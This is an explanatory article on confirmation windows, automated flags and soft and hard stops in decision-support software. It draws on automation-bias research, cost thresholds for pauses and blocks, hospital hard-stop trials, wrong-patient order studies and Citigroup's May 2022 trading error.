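# Confirmation steps and automated flags as safeguards in decision-support software

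## What these safeguards are and which errors they address

Decision-support software informs or recommends decisions that a person makes. Doctors use it to order medicines, traders to place orders, and military staff to review proposed targets. Both the software and its user can be wrong, so designers add safeguards that act before a decision takes effect. Confirmation steps make the user pause or confirm the decision. Automated flags compare the decision and its inputs with other information, and warn the user or halt the process if they conflict.

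For example, a doctor orders paracetamol for a feverish child. She picks the child from a list, then picks the medicine, and the software proposes a dose of 15 milligrams per kilogram, using the weight in the record. The child weighs 15 kilograms (33 pounds), but a nurse has typed 33 into a field that expects kilograms. The software proposes 495 milligrams instead of the correct 225, and the doctor signs the order.

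When she signs the order, a confirmation step would open a window showing the patient, the medicine and the dose, and the order would go no further until she confirmed. This is a form of friction, a step that designers deliberately add to an interface and that requires time or effort from the user before a decision takes effect. A cross-check automatically compares a decision's inputs with a rule, another source or an earlier state. Here it could compare the weight of 33 kilograms with the usual range for the child's age, or with the weight from a visit two months before. If they disagree, the software raises a flag, a signal that this decision or its inputs may be wrong.

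A flag can appear beside the dose without interrupting the doctor, or it can interrupt her with a soft or hard stop. A soft stop lets her override the flag and continue with the order. A hard stop blocks the order until she changes it or gets authorization from someone else, such as a pharmacist.

### Four sources of error

The doctor may intend the right order but click the wrong entry, such as the child's brother on the next line of the list or the adult tablet just below the syrup. This is a slip, the kind of error that confirmation steps catch best. Her intention is still correct, so a window that names the brother lets her notice the mistake if she reads it. A bare "Are you sure?" doesn't help, because she already believes she clicked the right entry. A cross-check catches a slip only when the result looks odd. An age rule will flag an adult tablet ordered for a small child, but an order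 for a brother of nearly the same age will probably go unflagged.

The weight in pounds is a different problem because the doctor did what she meant to do, but with a wrong input. An outdated weight, such as last year's, causes the same problem. If the window shows her 33 kilograms, she may well confirm it, even if asked twice, because she believes the record. Only information from outside the record can expose the error, such as an earlier weight, an age range, or the sight of the child. A cross-check can supply some of this if its second source is independent, but two systems that copy the same mistyped weight will show no discrepancy.

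In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) describe the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty accounting system led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters for embezzlement. Users accepted the system's errors despite substantial evidence that the records were wrong. Asking the same people for more confirmation would have changed little, since they already had that evidence and believed the records instead.

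Even with a correct weight, the software may produce a wrong recommendation because its dosing table is old or its model performs badly on children with liver disease. A cross-check on the inputs does not detect these errors, because the inputs are correct. A separate rule, such as a maximum dose, catches gross errors but misses moderate ones. The doctor must catch the rest using her own judgement, and a confirmation step helps only if it sends her back to the evidence. Researchers call accepting a wrong recommendation overreliance, and in experiments they measure it as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept.

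Finally, the doctor's own judgement can be wrong. If she mistakes a serious infection for a passing virus, she will enter the order she intended, but it will be based on the wrong diagnosis. Asking her to confirm it does not help, because she still believes the diagnosis. The software's recommendation may help by pointing to a sign she missed, and a cross-check can compare her order with the laboratory results. A hard stop that brings in a colleague adds a second judgement, but it also delays a doctor who is right and knows something that is not in the record.

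### Automation bias and the experiments behind it

Automation bias is giving an automated system's output more weight than the evidence warrants. In an error of commission, the user follows wrong advice, as when the doctor signs for 495 milligrams although the child in front of her plainly does not weigh 33 kilograms. In an error of omission, the user misses a problem because the software failed to flag it. For example, the doctor does not look at the child's other medicines because no interaction warning appears. *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study of airline-type cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, traced both errors to the use of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

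Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that such an error counts as automation bias only if contradicting evidence was available. A pilot who follows a false instruction while every instrument agrees with it has made an error, but automation bias does not explain it. They would also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. The doctor who relies on the mistyped weight shows automation bias only if she could see or look up the child's true weight.

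The early experiments were in aviation. In 1992, Mosier's group simulated an engine fire in which an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of the pilots followed this advice, while 25% made the same error with a traditional checklist. In the 1998 study, Mosier and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated scenarios designed to allow both kinds of error. The more experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission.

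Researchers have to test people on the same events without the aid to learn how many they would have missed anyway. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on work from the late 1990s, describes such an experiment with 80 students. Each flew eight short simulated flights, keeping a symbol on a moving target with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map for events that called for a button press. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid failed to announce six out of 100 events and gave a wrong directive on six others. The experimenters told these students that the aid was imperfect and that the gauges and the map were always right.

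Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives; 23% followed all six, and only one student followed none. The aided group still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was right most of the time. Removing it to prevent the new errors would have brought back a larger number of old ones. This balance holds for this task and this aid. If a missed event does far more harm than other errors, the aid can easily do more harm than good.

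A second experiment in the same report tested a confirmation prompt. Skitka tested 144 students, 48 alone and 96 in pairs, again with six unannounced events and six wrong directives. Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with each directive, but it made no difference to either kind of error. Adding a second person made no difference either, though that person also had multiplication problems to work through, perhaps much as a busy colleague would have other work. No form of training reduced errors of omission, but teaching students about the two errors and how to avoid them slightly reduced the number of wrong directives they followed. They followed 2.59 on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 after an instruction that they must verify.

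The word "Verify" failed as a safeguard because it appeared with both correct and incorrect directives, so it didn't indicate which ones needed checking.

### Attention as the mechanism

In 2010, human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed that the way people divide their attention links these errors. People can't watch everything they need to, so once an aid seems to be handling part of the work, they shift their attention from the raw information to other tasks. This usually works well because the aid is usually right. In their account, complacency, a term from research on people who monitor machines, and automation bias, a term from research on decisions, are overlapping results of this shift.

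Trust in the system causes the shift. Parasuraman and Manzey, quoted by Jovchevski and colleagues, described both phenomena as "induced by overtrust in the proper function of an automated system". They found more bias when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the analysis, and more when it doesn't show users how confident it is in each case. Workload, time pressure and the way an organisation divides accountability also affect bias.

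Skitka's results complicate the role of trust. The students put the aid's reliability at about 81 or 82%, when it was really 94%, but still followed most of its wrong directives. People can doubt a system in general and still not check it in a particular case. Trust was still relevant, since students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the tasks made more errors of both kinds. Automation bias can also occur without competing tasks. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that found it in single tasks such as reading electrocardiograms with computer support.

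A user may never look at information that contradicts the software, may look at it without taking it in, or may take it in and discount it. Jovchevski and colleagues call the bias weak when users do not consult the evidence and strong when they know of it and follow the system anyway. Showing the child's earlier weights next to the proposed dose therefore helps a doctor who would not have looked them up, but does little for one who sees them and still trusts the software more.

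### How far the effect persists with current AI

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review commissioned by governments, concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. The size and persistence of this bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The report also cites a study in which people who wrote with a chatbot's help shifted their opinions towards those the model suggested. A check on a single recommendation would not detect this shift.

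The main experimental example of these safeguards is a trial reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which 2,784 crowd workers in the United States checked greenhouse-gas figures against tables from company reports. Each person saw ten tables, each with a value described as correct "according to the AI", and accepted or rejected it. The researchers had actually written the values by hand to control the errors. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong value. Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a value, while the other half only had to click.

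Bengio and colleagues correctly cite the trial for the finding that people corrected fewer errors when correction took more effort. But requiring the extra typing also made people reject fewer correct values, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues controlled for who the participants were and how long they took. The requirement therefore changed which mistakes people made but hardly changed how many. Whether that is acceptable depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. In the doctor's case, a missed overdose is much worse than a needless query to the pharmacy.

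Participants caught 82% of the values with a misspelling or a swapped digit, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. One value was correct but looked wrong to anyone who did not know a technical distinction, and only 21% of participants judged it correctly. Reviewers can catch errors that are evident on the screen, but adding confirmation steps will not help them catch errors they lack the knowledge to recognize.

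People who disliked AI and automation caught more errors and were more accurate, but they also rejected more correct values. This is a correlation, and Beck and colleagues had attitude scores for only 1,230 participants, fewer than half. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference. Whether the first three values were all right or all wrong also made no difference, although Bengio and colleagues, drawing on other research, write that early interactions strongly shape later behaviour. Three tables may be too few to form a habit.

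It is unclear how much of this applies to professionals. Among the experiments in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as guessing whether a defendant would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker or absent when domain experts did something close to their real work. But Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Dratsch and others in which wrong recommendations significantly lowered the accuracy of radiologists reading mammograms, at every level of experience. A hospital therefore can't assume that its own error rate matches the laboratory rate or that it is zero.

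### Three other ways in which people respond badly

Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, in which people give a system's output less weight than its accuracy warrants. Its best-known form follows a visible mistake. Dietvorst and others showed in 2015 that people who have seen an algorithm err avoid using it even when it outperforms human judgement, as Beck and colleagues and Jovchevski and colleagues both report. For example, a doctor who once caught the software recommending a wrong dose may later ignore its correct recommendations. A test that counts only how often people accept wrong recommendations will miss this, because someone who rejects every recommendation gets a perfect score.

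Alert fatigue occurs when users respond less to flags because there are many and most are false or irrelevant. It is partly a sensible adaptation. If nineteen of every twenty weight warnings concern children who are merely large for their age, a doctor who dismisses them all is right nineteen times and saves time. But she also dismisses the twentieth, which looks the same as the others. Fatigue from one rule can spread to related rules, because users learn to dismiss the window and may not read which check raised it.

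Habituation is the weakening of attention to a stimulus because it is repeated, even when the stimulus is accurate. If a confirmation window correctly restates every order, the doctor will eventually close it as a routine part of signing, without reading the patient's name, and so confirm the slips it was meant to catch. Better accuracy fixes alert fatigue but not habituation. To reduce habituation, the designer has to interrupt less often or change what the user sees and does.

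### Why one remedy can worsen another problem

Suppose a hospital adds more cross-checks to reduce errors of omission. Each check catches some errors, but together they produce more flags, most of them false if real errors are rare, and alert fatigue grows. The hospital then switches off the rules that raise the most false alarms. The doctors have come to expect a warning when something is wrong, so they take the absence of one as an all-clear and again make errors of omission.

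In selective prediction, the software withholds its output on cases where it is likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that this reduced the overall harm from automation bias among clinicians but increased false negatives (missed positive cases). A plausible reason is that clinicians take the missing output as a sign that there is nothing to find.

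Warnings about the software's weaknesses also have a drawback. Skitka's training reduced commission errors, but a training programme that dwells on failures could push users into algorithm aversion. If the system is right 94% of the time, most of the advice they then reject will be good.

Which choice requires extra effort matters at least as much as how much effort it requires. If the doctor must write a reason to reject a dose but can accept it with one click, the interface favours acceptance whether or not the dose is right, much as the typing requirement did for Beck's participants. If she must give a reason to accept, the interface favours rejection, and every correct recommendation takes longer to accept. Cognitive forcing makes her reason about the case before she accepts a recommendation. It is meant to avoid favouring either choice, but it takes attention that another patient may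 need.

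## Deciding how strong a stop should be

An interruption takes time and attention even when the decision was right, so a designer has to choose how strong to make it. The choice depends mainly on whether the user can reverse the decision, how much harm an error does, and how much harm a delay does.

### From undo to hard stop

The weakest option lets the decision through and gives the user a way to undo it. Email programs do this when they hold a sent message for a few seconds. A hospital can treat routine blood tests the same way, because the doctor can cancel the order until a nurse draws the blood. This doesn't delay correct orders. But undo only helps a user who notices the error while there is still time to reverse it. It suits slips, which people often see just after they click, but is useless for a trade that executes in milliseconds.

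A passive notice puts information next to the decision and requires no response. Reading it takes only a glance, so it suits cases where the user is usually right or where even a short delay is dangerous. However, the user may never look at it. There is also less evidence about passive notices. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of medication alerts, covers 69 studies, and most of the alerts in them interrupted the prescriber.

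A soft stop, which the user can usually pass with one click, suits errors that are serious and hard to reverse, provided that the user can recognize the error on a second look. Requiring the user to give a reason adds effort and leaves a record. A pharmacist who later reads "has taken both drugs for years" can judge whether the override was sound. The effort discourages correct overrides as well as careless ones, though, and some users will type a single character just to get past the box. Some hospitals ask for a password instead. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) examines such a system at Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan.

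A hard stop suits errors that are severe and irreversible and that the software can identify with high confidence. If the stop blocks a correct action, that action must be able to wait, or someone must be able to release it quickly.

Researchers do not use the term "hard stop" consistently. In *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, a hard stop is any alert that the prescriber must answer before moving on, which most designers would call a soft stop. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018), in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*, reserve the term for alerts that the user cannot override alone. Anyone comparing results therefore has to check what each alert allowed the user to do.

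### When a pause is worth its cost

Let q be the chance that a decision is wrong, and r the share of wrong decisions that the user catches because of the pause. If an uncaught error causes a loss of L, the pause saves q × r × L on the average decision. The pause itself costs c, and the user pays this on every decision, right or wrong. The pause is worth having when

q × r × L > c

Both sides have to be in the same unit, such as money or staff time. An error that is easy to undo has a smaller L. Delay increases c. For a routine prescription, c is a few seconds of a doctor's time, but in a cardiac arrest it includes harm to the patient.

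In an invented hospital, doctors sign 100,000 orders a month, of which 1 in 1,000, or 100, are wrong. A confirmation window catches 40% of the wrong ones, so r is 0.4. Each error that gets through takes an average of 100 staff-hours in extra treatment and investigation, so catching 40 saves 4,000 staff-hours a month. Spread over all 100,000 orders, this is 0.04 hours each, or 144 seconds. Any pause shorter than that saves more time than it takes. A ten-second window would take about 278 staff-hours a month and save 4,000.

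This is an upper limit, and the hospital can't keep adding windows until they take up 144 seconds. A second window can only catch errors that the first one missed, and the same people would be answering much the same question. The calculation also treats r as fixed, although habituation will reduce it if the window appears on every order. The ten-second window is no longer worthwhile once r falls below about 3%. It could plausibly fall that low, since the word "Verify" in Skitka's experiment had no measurable effect on how many wrong directives people caught. To keep r high, the hospital has good reason to show the window on fewer orders, even though the arithmetic appears to justify showing it on all of them.

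### When a block is worth its cost

A hard stop has a different balance of costs. If the decision is wrong, the block prevents the loss L. If the decision is right, the block causes a harm D, such as a delayed treatment or a missed trade. The expected saving is q × L and the expected harm is (1 − q) × D, so a block is worth having when

q × L > (1 − q) × D

Moving the terms in q to one side gives q × (L + D) > D, or

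q > D / (L + D)

Suppose that blocking a correct order loses the hospital 10 staff-hours and an error loses it 100. The threshold is then 10/110, or about 9%. Only 0.1% of all orders are wrong, so blocking every order would lose far more time than it saved. The hospital first needs a cross-check that flags suspicious orders. q is then the flag precision, the share of flagged orders that are wrong, and blocking the flagged orders is worthwhile if q is above the threshold.

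This threshold compares a hard stop with doing nothing. Most hospitals could use a soft stop instead, and a hard stop is more difficult to justify against that alternative. Suppose the cross-check flags 500 orders a month and 50 of them are wrong, a precision of 10%. A hard stop prevents 50 errors and saves 5,000 staff-hours, but it also blocks 450 correct orders, which wastes 4,500 staff-hours and leaves a net gain of 500. A soft stop that takes one minute per order and catches 40% of the errors saves 2,000 staff-hours and uses about eight, for a net gain of about 1,990. The soft stop is therefore the better choice, even though the cross-check's precision is above the 9% threshold for a hard stop.

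A block improves on a soft stop only by preventing the errors that the soft stop would miss, a share of 1 − r. Ignoring the small burden of the pause, the block is better when q exceeds D / ((1 − r) × L + D). In the hospital, this threshold is 10/70, or about 14%. The more errors the soft stop catches, the more precise a flag must be for a block to be better.

Both rules use averages, which are often poorly estimated. The hospital may know how many orders it cancels, but it can only guess at D because nobody routinely records the harm done by a delay, so it should repeat the calculation with a range of values. If D could be anywhere between 5 and 30 staff-hours, the threshold for choosing a block over doing nothing runs from about 5% to 23%. A flag with 60% precision justifies a block across that whole range, but one with 12% precision justifies it only for the lower values of D.

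### Chow's rule

Chow worked out a rule for a closely related problem, which is when a classifier (a program that sorts cases into categories) should decline to answer and leave a case to someone else. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) sets out the rule for two categories, with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer and c for declining. The classifier declines when the chance that its best answer is wrong reaches c. If c is 0.2, it answers yes when the probability of yes is above 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and otherwise declines.

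If a wrong answer causes harm L instead of 1, the classifier declines when q × L exceeds c, which is the pause rule with r equal to 1. Chow's rule assumes that declining always removes the error, whereas a pause only gives the user a chance to catch it. Chow's rule also differs from the block rule, because declining does harm c in every declined case, whereas a block does harm D only when the blocked decision was right. The difference is small when D is much smaller than L. If the hospital lost the 10 staff-hours on every blocked order, the threshold would be 10% instead of 9%.

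*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the penalty for declining varies from case to case. In a hospital, the same drug warning could be a hard stop on an outpatient prescription and a soft stop in the emergency department, where an hour's delay does more harm.

Chow's rule requires the probabilities as well as the costs of errors and of declining, as *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) points out. The probabilities are harder to estimate. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and others, who showed that the rule performs badly when the probability estimates are significantly wrong and proposed separate thresholds for different categories. The block rule has the same weakness. If the hospital believes 12% of its flagged orders are wrong when the real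 figure is 6%, it will install a hard stop that does more harm than good.

More recently, *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) adds the cost of a human review and the reviewer's error rate to the calculation of when referring a case breaks even. The error rate plays much the same role as r. *READY or Not* (2026), which deals with AI agents in companies, starts from a required level of reliability for a whole workflow instead of looking only for the best rate of referral. An organisation may prefer this approach where a single error could be catastrophic, because a rule based on averages can allow a rare disaster in exchange for many small savings.

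### Hard stops in hospitals

Brian Strom and colleagues ran the best-known trial of a hard stop at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia in 2006 and 2007, and published it in 2010. The stop was meant for clinicians prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that can increase the risk of bleeding in people who take warfarin. The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to standard practice or to a "nearly hard stop" that appeared when they ordered one drug for a patient on the other. The People's Pharmacy, a consumer health website, reports that the stop made doctors check with a pharmacist.

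The hard stop changed what clinicians prescribed. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that 57.2% of the 194 alerts in the hard-stop group led to the desired response, compared with 13.5% of alerts in the control group. The desired response was not reordering the drug within ten minutes, and it followed about 85 more of the hard-stop alerts than expected at the control group's rate.

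The university's review board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the hard-stop group had waited for treatment they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, none were harmed. The People's Pharmacy reports that the longest delay was three days.

These figures amount to about 21 avoided combinations for every delay, but most patients who take both drugs will not have a serious bleed. L is therefore the loss from a bleed multiplied by a fairly small chance that one occurs. If one avoided combination in 50 would have led to a serious bleed (an invented figure), the stop prevented fewer than two bleeds and caused four delays. The main measure also made the stop look better than it was, because it counted giving up on a drug that the patient urgently needed as the desired response.

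Powers and colleagues reviewed 32 articles on hard stops in health records, and most of the studies that measured care or patients' health found an improvement. Four studies compared hard stops directly with soft stops, and the hard stop did better in three. The fourth tested reminders to renew orders for restraining a patient, and both kinds of stop worked better than no alert but did not differ from each other. In one comparison, a hard stop on duplicate laboratory tests saved significantly more money than a soft stop.

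A hard stop is close to ideal for duplicate tests. The software has a record of the earlier test, so the flag is nearly always right, and a patient who has just had a test can usually wait for a second one. In the warfarin trial, the software could detect that the two drugs were on the same record but not how urgently the patient needed them.

None of the four studies compared rates of patient harm under the two kinds of stop. The review is therefore good evidence that hard stops change behaviour more than soft stops do, but much weaker evidence that they make patients safer. An alert can change behaviour without making patients safer. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* includes a study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten courses of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery.

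Users also find ways round hard stops. Of the ten studies in the review that looked at users' experience, three found poor acceptance, and TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* reports what happened in each. In one study, doctors at a hospital avoided a note template because it made them record the purpose of chemotherapy before continuing, and documentation did not increase. In another, the researchers suspected users of entering false data to stay below the value that triggered the stop. In the third, doctors clicked through a compulsory pain assessment by the fastest route, even when this left contradictory entries in the record.

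A false entry does more damage than an ordinary override. After an override, the record still holds the true weight or test result, and other cross-checks can use it. A doctor who types in a lower weight to get past a dose limit leaves an error that later users and checks will rely on. The block rule doesn't include this harm, and a designer who expects workarounds should add it to D.

Where users accepted hard stops, the researchers credited involving users in the design, revising the stops several times and responding quickly to complaints. One study attributed acceptance to the small number of hard stops.

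### The Citigroup order of May 2022

Citigroup's London trading business had the opposite problem, because it relied on soft stops for an error that needed a hard one. On 2 May 2022, a trader there meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) later fined the firm £27.8 million, and its *Final Notice* (2024) reports that the trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of a share index instead of the field for the order's value. This created a basket of 349 share orders worth $444 billion.

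The trader checked the size in a single field, which should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index price. The price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 instead of $7,684.40, and the field showed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct total.

A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of banks and large investment firms, 65 were hard blocks and the rest were soft. The trader could cancel everything or override all the soft warnings with one click, and overrode them without scrolling down. One of these warnings applied to any basket above $100 million. Because of the missing price, it gave no value and read only "Due to lack of market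 data, Wave notional cannot be found".

The two hard blocks applied to each share order separately, at $2 billion or 200 million shares. They stopped the 58 largest orders and let the other 291 continue, although the same typing error had produced all of them. The last confirmation window did show the total, about $196 billion, but the trader clicked "OK" and confirmed the order.

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
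|---|---|---|
| Basket as entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to the trading algorithm's system | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected there on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Never suspended | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The trader noticed the problem 11 minutes after placing the order and cancelled it three minutes later. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had fallen just over 4%. The firm lost $48 million.

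A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have stopped all 349 orders. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, and in 2022 its limit was $4 billion. That is almost 70 times what the London trader meant to sell, so a basket above the limit was very likely to be a mistake. Blocking a correct order would also have done only modest harm, because the algorithm would have spread the selling over the rest of the day. With q close to 1 and D small, the block rule clearly supports a hard block. Citigroup added the $4 billion block in London 11 days after the error, and cut the limit on single share orders from $2 billion to $250 million.

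Setting a hard stop also means choosing what it applies to. The blocks on single orders were strong, but the mistake was in the size of the basket. When one typing error can affect hundreds of orders, a hard block on some of them is good evidence that the rest are wrong too, and the software could hold the whole basket until someone has checked it.

An earlier incident had suggested that traders did not read the warnings. In November 2020, according to the PRA, a trader on the same desk closed a warning about price limits and sent the orders on. The trader explained that the warning often appeared because of problems with market data. When alert fatigue has taught users to dismiss a soft stop, its r is close to zero, however large the number it displays. We can't tell from the notices how often the same window caught an error on other days, because regulators write about the failures.

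### Who may release a hard stop

In hospitals, a pharmacist or medical specialist often releases a hard stop, as *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes. This person should know enough to judge the case and not be under the same pressure to finish it. They must also be available whenever the stop is in force, because the harm from a block depends largely on how long the release takes. If keeping a pharmacist on call at the invented hospital cuts D from 10 staff-hours to 1, the threshold for a block falls from about 9% to about 1%.

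A quick review by a second person is no use if that person approves everything. If the pharmacist holds back only half of the wrong orders, the block saves half as much, and the threshold rises from 9% to 10/60, or about 17%. Skitka's pairs of students made as many errors as students working alone, so a hospital should not assume that the second person to sign will judge the order independently. The release button should work only after the pharmacist has looked at the reason for the stop and the evidence behind it.

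Citigroup had a desk with the authority to release suspended orders, but its staff were on leave on the day of the error, and one post there had been vacant for a year. The team covering for them, which normally watched orders from outside clients, did not pass on the suspensions or any of the 284 alerts about unusually large orders. As the market fell, that team was answering clients' questions about the fall.

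Changing the limit can also release a stop, so it needs the same control. According to the PRA, traders in another part of the firm made about 985 changes to the maximum size in a system that sent prices to clients between January 2020 and February 2021. Each change needed a committee's approval, but the traders did not know this and never asked for approval. A loosened limit can also outlast the reason for it. Citigroup's trading system suspended an order if the share price moved by more than a set percentage, and in March 2020 the firm raised this from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile. Nobody reviewed the change until after the error in May 2022. With an expiry date, someone would have had to decide whether 15% was still right.

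Some decisions can't wait even for a pharmacist who answers at once. For these, hospitals provide emergency access, often called "break the glass", which lets a user pass a hard stop immediately. Each use is recorded and later reviewed. In effect, the hospital authorizes the override in advance for specified circumstances, such as when a patient's life is at risk. With emergency access, the two patients in the Philadelphia trial who were waiting for an antibiotic might have received it sooner.

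The software should automatically log the user, the time, the patient, the order, the flag that stopped it, and the values the cross-check used. It should save these values as they were at that moment, because a later correction to the record could make the override look unreasonable. The user should only have to pick a reason from a short list, and can add details once the patient is safe. The software should also message the pharmacist immediately, because the pharmacist may still be able to stop a wrong dose before a nurse gives it.

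Someone other than the user should then review every emergency override, preferably within a day or so. If one rule accounts for most of the overrides and most of them prove correct, the rule is too strict or its delays do more harm than the designers assumed, and a soft stop may be better. A log of overrides is useful only if someone reads it. In 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that managers in its share-trading business were not monitoring overrides of soft limits, including those in the order system that the trader used in May 2022.

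## Designing confirmation steps

To catch a slip in a confirmation window, a doctor has to read the patient's name, notice that it is wrong, and stop before she clicks the button. Habituation makes her less likely to look at the name and read it. If she picks the wrong patient once in 1,700 orders, roughly the rate researchers have measured in hospitals, the other 1,699 windows show the right name. A designer can respond by describing the click's specific consequence in the window, making her re-enter a detail, or locking the button for a few seconds. The designer can also change the screen so that she makes fewer slips.

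### Counting wrong-patient orders

Slips of this kind are hard to study because they are rare and clinicians seldom report them. Voluntary reports had suggested an average of nine wrong-patient orders per hospital each year, according to Columbia University's *Our Impact*. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, instead searched order records for slips that clinicians appeared to have noticed and corrected. In these cases, the clinician places an order for one patient, cancels it within ten minutes, and places it for a different patient within the next ten. The researchers called this a retract-and-reorder event.

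The researchers phoned the clinicians soon after these events to check whether they were slips. They confirmed 170 of 223 events (76.2%) as wrong-patient orders. They then used the measure to estimate that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University puts this at 58 per 100,000 orders. One clinician in six made the error, and one inpatient in 37 received an order meant for someone else.

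Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) explain in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* that the measure counts only near misses, which clinicians catch and correct themselves before the order reaches the patient. If a nurse catches the wrong order, or nobody does, the measure doesn't count it. Anyone who uses the measure to judge a confirmation step therefore assumes that noticed and unnoticed slips rise and fall together. This is plausible, because the same wrong click causes both, but a confirmation step could change the share of slips that clinicians notice. If clinicians came to rely on the confirmation window and stopped rechecking their finished orders, they would retract fewer of the wrong ones, and the measure would fall even if the number of slips stayed the same.

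Wrong-patient orders are also a small part of the problem. Spector and colleagues examined 21.4 million orders from a large health system in 2018 and found that clinicians cancelled 385,965 of them within 30 minutes. About 11,500 of these fitted the wrong-patient pattern. In about 112,000 cases, the clinician reordered for the same patient with a different dose, frequency or other detail. Some of these were probably changes of mind, but a confirmation window that shows only the patient's name can't catch the ones that were mistakes. Adding the medicine, dose and frequency could catch some, although the window would take longer to read.

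### A click compared with typing

From December 2010 to June 2011, Adelman and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 4,028 clinicians. One group ordered as usual. A second group saw the patient's name, sex and age when they opened the order screen, and had to click once to verify them. A third group had to type the patient's initials, sex and age before the order screen would open. The trial covered 901,776 ordering sessions, each a series of orders for one patient. ECRI's *Two Interventions to Reduce Wrong-Patient CPOE Orders* (2012) gives the total as about 3.3 million orders.

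The single click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and typing reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). Because these events are rare, their rate fell by almost the same percentages. The trial is good evidence that typing works better than a click, because it tested both at the same hospitals at the same time and assigned clinicians to them at random.

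Typing probably works better because the doctor has to produce the answer instead of agreeing with one. If she types the initials of the child she has in mind, the software can compare them with the open record and catch a mistake she hasn't noticed. But if she copies the initials from the top of the screen, they will match even when she has the wrong record open. Hiding the name while she types would prevent this. Two brothers whose first names start with the same letter have the same initials and sex, so only their ages would reveal a mix-up.

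Typing takes longer than clicking, so the pause rule favors typing only if the additional harm it prevents outweighs the extra time. Suppose two in every 1,000 sessions contain a wrong-patient order, and typing takes six seconds longer than a click. With the trial's percentages, a click would prevent 0.32 of these errors and typing 0.8. Typing would therefore prevent 0.48 more errors for an extra 6,000 seconds of work, or about 3.5 hours for each additional error prevented. A hospital would choose typing if the average error caused a greater loss than 3.5 hours of work.

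A hospital in the Bronx later tried a similar design in its emergency department. Clinicians had to enter the patient's initials and year of birth before placing an order, and *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) reports a 35% fall in near misses over eight weeks. The team's slides for HIMSS, a health technology association, show a fall from 6.125 to 4 events a week, which amounts to 49 and 32 events over eight weeks. With such small numbers and no control group, chance or some other change in the department could explain much of the difference. The result is consistent with Adelman's trial but adds little to it.

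### A forced delay

Briefly locking the confirm button prevents reflexive clicks without making the user type anything. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) reports on a confirmation window with this kind of delay in five emergency departments. The window opened at the start of each ordering session, and clinicians could confirm the patient's identity only after 2.5 seconds.

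Wrong-patient orders fell immediately by 30%, from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders, according to NEJM Journal Watch. The reduction remained when the researchers used inpatients as a comparison group, which makes it less likely that a general trend in the hospitals caused it. After two years, the rate was still 24.8% lower than before. The window had therefore kept about five-sixths of its effect, although other changes in the departments could have affected the rate over that time.

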